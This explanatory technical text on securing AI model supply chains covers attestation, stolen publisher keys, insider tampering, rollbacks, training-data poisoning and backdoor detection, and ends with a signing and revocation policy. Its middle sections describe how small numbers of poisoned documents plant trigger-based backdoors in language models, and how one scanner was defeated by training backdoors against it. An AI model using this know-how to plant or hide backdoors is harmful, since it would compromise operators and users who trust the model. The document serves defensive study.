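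The attestation of any component that an attacker could use to steal user data also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One available root is Google's Titan security chip, which checks the hardware and the boot process. An attacker with only an extracted Intel key would still need to defeat another vendor's protection. This is much stronger than trusting one chip maker, although someone inside the data centre could try to attack both chips in the same machine.

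The expansion also removes one criticism of the original design, since Apple no longer makes all the hardware or runs all the data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that hosts the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect it. Because Apple introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, early users didn't necessarily have all of them. Apple kept complete control over which PCC software its devices trust, so the reference values still come from Apple alone.

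## When a trusted source delivers a harmful or outdated file

Attestation can show a hospital that a server is running the exact release its operator published. The attestation, signature and digests are still valid if that release is harmful. A genuine source can deliver a bad file because someone stole its key, an insider or intruder tampered with the file before signing, or nobody noticed that the training data was poisoned. The source may also have released a file in good faith and later found a serious flaw in it.

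### Stolen publisher keys

Suppose a thief copies the private key of the 70-billion-parameter model's developer and uses it to sign a "bug-fix release" with altered weights. The release passes the signature check, so servers that accept anything the developer signs will load it at their next update. Servers with pinned digests will reject it until the organisation approves it, which gives the developer time to discover the theft.

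If the servers also require an entry in a transparency log, a developer who monitors the log could notice the theft within minutes, rather than perhaps first hearing of it from a customer.

After discovering that a signing key was stolen, the developer revokes it, but operators then have to separate the developer's old signatures from the thief's. A log or an independent timestamping service can show which signatures predate the theft, because it records when it first received each one. The date inside a signature is unreliable because the thief can write any date. Without an independent record, the developer has to sign every good release again with a new key. In the meantime, an organisation that pinned its files before the theft can keep running them.

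### Insiders

To catch an insider who alters a finished model, CoSAI recommends signing one claim at the end of training and another at publication. If the two claims contain different digests for the same file, someone changed it in between, and an automatic comparison can stop the release before any customer downloads it. The publisher needs a provenance statement for any legitimate change, such as a conversion to another format. The comparison offers no protection if one person can sign both claims.

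An insider who alters the training code or data is harder to catch, because the weights are already compromised when the training pipeline generates its first claim about them. A second person who reviews changes to the code and data could catch the alteration before training starts. After that, the signatures, digests and provenance statements can all be correct, and only an examination of the data or the model could reveal the problem.

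### SolarWinds and Thompson's compiler

In 2020, intruders added a backdoor to a SolarWinds network management product while the company's own build system was compiling it. SolarWinds signed the result and began sending it to customers as a normal update that spring. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December. HiddenLayer says the backdoored libraries went undetected for months partly because they had a valid certificate.

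HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, uses the SolarWinds case to argue for scanning files as well as checking signatures. The general point is sound, but many SolarWinds customers presumably ran antivirus software already, and it evidently didn't recognise the new malware. Digest pinning would only have delayed the update, because a customer who tested the update for a week and saw nothing wrong would have approved it. A provenance statement would have been no better, because the intruders controlled the build system that would have issued it.

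An independent rebuild could have caught the backdoor before release. The source code in the company's repository didn't contain it, so building that code on a second system would have produced different bytes. This check works only if the build is reproducible.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the limit of this approach in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program:

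1. The attacker changes the compiler so that when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new compiler contains the attack, so reading the source doesn't reveal it. Two people who rebuild the login program with the same bad compiler will get identical bytes and wrongly conclude that the program is safe. An unrelated second compiler can expose the attack, but its users have to trust that compiler, or at least trust that the same attacker didn't compromise both. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves, and that it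 may be more important to trust the people who wrote it.

If two of the organisation's employees quantise the base model on separate machines that run the same compromised container image, the digests of their 4-bit copies will match even though both copies are bad. Clean training data and code also don't make an adapter safe to serve if its base model has a backdoor.

### Old releases that still verify

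In a rollback, the origin is genuine and every signed statement about the file is true. For example, a container image that includes a version of Diffusers older than 0.38.0 still has a valid signature, even though that version can run a repository's code without permission.

A minimum version, like Secure Boot's generation numbers, blocks a flawed old image when a server tries to load it, but only after someone has found the flaw and raised the minimum. Model files don't form a single sequence of versions. For example, a 4-bit copy isn't a later version of the 16-bit original, and a new translation adapter doesn't replace an older coding adapter. The organisation should therefore number each artifact's releases separately and put the artifact's name and release number in the signed manifest.

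As on Android phones, the minimum allowed version should normally rise only after the new release has run successfully, so that operators can return to the old one if the new one makes the model slower or worse. The exception is when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old release.

An attacker can also block updates so that a server never receives a new minimum version. The usual defence is to put an expiry date on the signed list of approved files. If a server can't get a new list before the old one expires, it stops loading files. This is safer, but it means a network failure can cause an outage.

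### Poisoned training data

Poisoning attacks put harmful examples into a model's training data. The attacker needs no access to the developer's systems if the developer collects text from the public web. The most informative test so far comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, with the aim of making the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

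The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't prevent the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the organisation does each week. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. An organisation therefore can't protect its adapters just by adding more clean data.

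The study has several limits:

- It stops at 13 billion parameters. Sharif's draft describes the result as applying to a model of any size, which goes further than the evidence.
- The backdoors were simple. Making a model write gibberish or switch from English to German may take fewer examples than making an AI agent steal files in one particular situation.
- The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.
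- The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set and past any filters.

A poisoned model passes the digest, signature and provenance checks even if an honest developer has recorded every input. A data filter could catch the poison before training. Otherwise, the poison remains until someone finds it by inspecting the model or by chance, which may take years.

Provenance statements become useful once someone has found poisoned data. CoSAI notes that auditors can use a faulty model's signed claims to trace it back to a compromised data source. The organisation could search its 2,600 yearly adapter records for the bad dataset's digest and withdraw every affected adapter the same day.

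### How well scanners find backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which often makes it repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner then collects suspicious phrases from the output and tests each one. A trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer much less random. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

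According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of 13.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the harmful output varies, as with insecure code. Triggers that are topics instead of phrases may also be a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried sampling text from a model whose backdoor concerned an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling idea, not Microsoft's complete scanner.

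A second approach examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tune amplifies some tokens, so the method compares the scores with those of about five clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate detection test, the method flagged none of six clean models.

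Khilar also tried to defeat the method by penalising the pattern the scanner looks for when training the backdoored models. The method then failed on every model, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Published scanners may therefore do much better against careless attackers than against attackers who know how they work.

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifts towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. This method needs neither the weights nor a base model. For image generators, *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters against every token in the vocabulary.

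| Scanner | Backdoors found | False alarms | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 models with fixed outputs | 0 of 13 clean models | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Khilar | A trigger token in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | Two language models of roughly 360 million parameters |
| Hasan and Hossain | At least one backdoor in 5 of 6 models | 2, with 92.0% of reported findings correct | Language models, 3 to 15 billion parameters |
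| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% of backdoored adapters | 10.95% of clean adapters | Adapters for image models |

These rates come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the scanners. At the 10.95% false-alarm rate in the last row, scanning 50 clean adapters a week would produce five or six false alarms a week. False alarms are a bigger problem for a hub. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 would find about 97 of the 100 backdoored adapters but also flag about 10,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

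None of the language models in the table is as large as the organisation's. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found the planted one, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

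Trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. A defender could try every token individually, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases. One group of backdoors had no trigger phrase and responded to any discussion of a certain person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though they suggest being suspicious of a model that is unusually easy to prompt into misbehaving.

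The final report of TrojAI, a larger research programme that US intelligence began in 2019, similarly found that analysing weights works best on small models and much less well on large ones (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Searching for the trigger worked better but needed far more computing. The report also describes completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, so an operator whose scanner finds one should replace the model rather than try to repair it.

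### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that answer +1 or −1, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly and reverse the answer.

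Their first theorem applies to every training method. Its only assumption, which nearly all cryptography shares, is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and flips the model's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody can feasibly find such an input without the signing key, so testing the model won't reveal the added part. But someone who examines the model's structure might notice it, since this method doesn't try to hide it.

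The second theorem covers a defender who can see everything, including the weights and training data, but it applies to a much narrower type of model. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, which flips the sign of the answer.

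Under the theorem, no polynomial-time test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers also relies on them. For an input with $d$ numbers, the attacker needs to change only about $d^\varepsilon$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number.

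This rules out a test that finds every backdoor in every kind of model, but it leaves largely open whether a scanner can find the backdoors in ordinary language models. The second theorem's classifier has one hidden layer, and training never changes the random numbers in it. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoor could survive such training. The attacker must also control the random numbers, so a customer who supplied them could prevent this particular attack. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors made by poisoning data, which the paper suggests would probably be detectable.

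Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proving that an attacker can hide backdoors in a large class of deeper networks so well that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reliably reveal them. Their attacker also builds the backdoor into the model directly, and can use it to find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

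In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that poisoning can't hide a backdoor's rule in this way. The attacker's examples have to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. The proof doesn't cover detecting a backdoor, and the defender first needs examples of triggers, so the result would help an organisation block further attacks after an incident but not notice the first one.

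### Threats and rules compared

The table assumes that the organisation approved one good release before the attack, except for poisoning, which may already be in the approved release. "Provenance" means a statement that a build or training service signs with its own key.

| Threat | Digest pinning | Signer rule | Place rule | Provenance | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host swaps a file | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the swap happens after the operator builds the volume | Blocks it | May find it |
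| A thief signs with the publisher's key | Blocks it until someone approves the file | Accepts it | Accepts it if an updater copies it to the volume | Blocks it if the thief lacks the service's key | May find it |
| An insider changes a finished model before signing | Blocks it until someone approves the file | Accepts it | Accepts it if an updater copies it to the volume | Blocks it if the statement covers the unaltered model | May find it |
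| An intruder controls the build system | Blocks it until someone approves the file | Accepts it | Accepts it if an updater copies it to the volume | Accepts it, unless an independent rebuild must match | May find it |
| Someone restores an old, flawed release | Accepts it if the digest is still listed | Accepts it without a minimum version | Accepts it if the old volume is still valid | Accepts it without a minimum version | Finds known flaws |
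| The training data contained poison | Accepts it after approval | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it | May find it |

Digest pinning does best in the first four rows, but in three of them it only holds the file back until someone approves it. The organisation will still install the bad file, only later, unless someone uses the delay to inspect it, compare it with a rebuild or wait for news of a theft.

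### A policy for the running example

The organisation can combine these rules. For an artifact of type $c$ with bytes $x$, signature $\sigma$ and version $v$, a server would load it only if

$$H(x) \in S, \quad \mathrm{Verify}(k, H(x), \sigma) = \text{true for some } k \in K_c, \quad v \ge v_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad H(x) \notin R.$$

$S$ is the list of approved digests, $K_c$ is the set of keys that may sign this type of artifact, $v_{\min}$ is the artifact's minimum version and $R$ is the list of revoked digests. Because each type has separate keys, someone who steals the adapter pipeline's key can't sign an inference engine. The separate revocation list stops an automated job from adding a file again after the organisation deletes its digest from $S$, and the organisation can send the list out without waiting for the next weekly release.

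| Artifact | Who must sign | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 4-bit copy | Two employees, after checking the developer's signature if there is one | One test server, then 5% of requests for a week |
| Weekly adapters | The training pipeline and the separate release job | 5% of requests for a day |
| Engine image, with its chat template and wrapper | The build service and two employees | One test server, then 5% of requests for two days |
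| Keys, minimum versions and other policy changes | Two employees | One test server, then all servers |
| Revocations | One employee | All servers at once |

The two employees should keep their keys on separate devices and do separate checks. If both rely on the same test report, the second signature protects against a stolen key but not against a mistake in the report. This procedure would be tiresome for 2,600 adapters a year, but monthly engine releases and an occasional new model or policy change might need only about 20 double approvals. Revocation needs only one employee because a delay could cause harm. A malicious employee could use that power to cause an outage, but not to load a harmful file.

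A staged release will probably expose an engine that crashes or an adapter that gives bad answers, but it is a poor test for backdoors. If the service handles 200,000 requests a day, a 5% stage receives 10,000 of them, and a trigger that appears by chance in one request in a million has only about a 1% chance of turning up. The scans and behavioural tests therefore have to happen before the release job signs. Urgent security fixes can skip the waiting period, but they should still need both employees' signatures, since an attacker could label a harmful update as urgent.

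The organisation could make each signed revocation list valid for 24 hours, so that a server with an older list refuses to load anything new. But a check at loading time won't remove a model or adapter already in memory, and a GPU server may run for weeks without reloading its model. The server should also compare its loaded files with each new list and unload any that appear on it.

Withdrawing the base model would cause the most disruption, because all 50 adapters would stop loading. Each adapter's record names the base model that the organisation tested it with. The organisation should therefore keep a second base model ready, with a set of adapters tested on it. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest choice, but it may have been trained on the same poisoned data.
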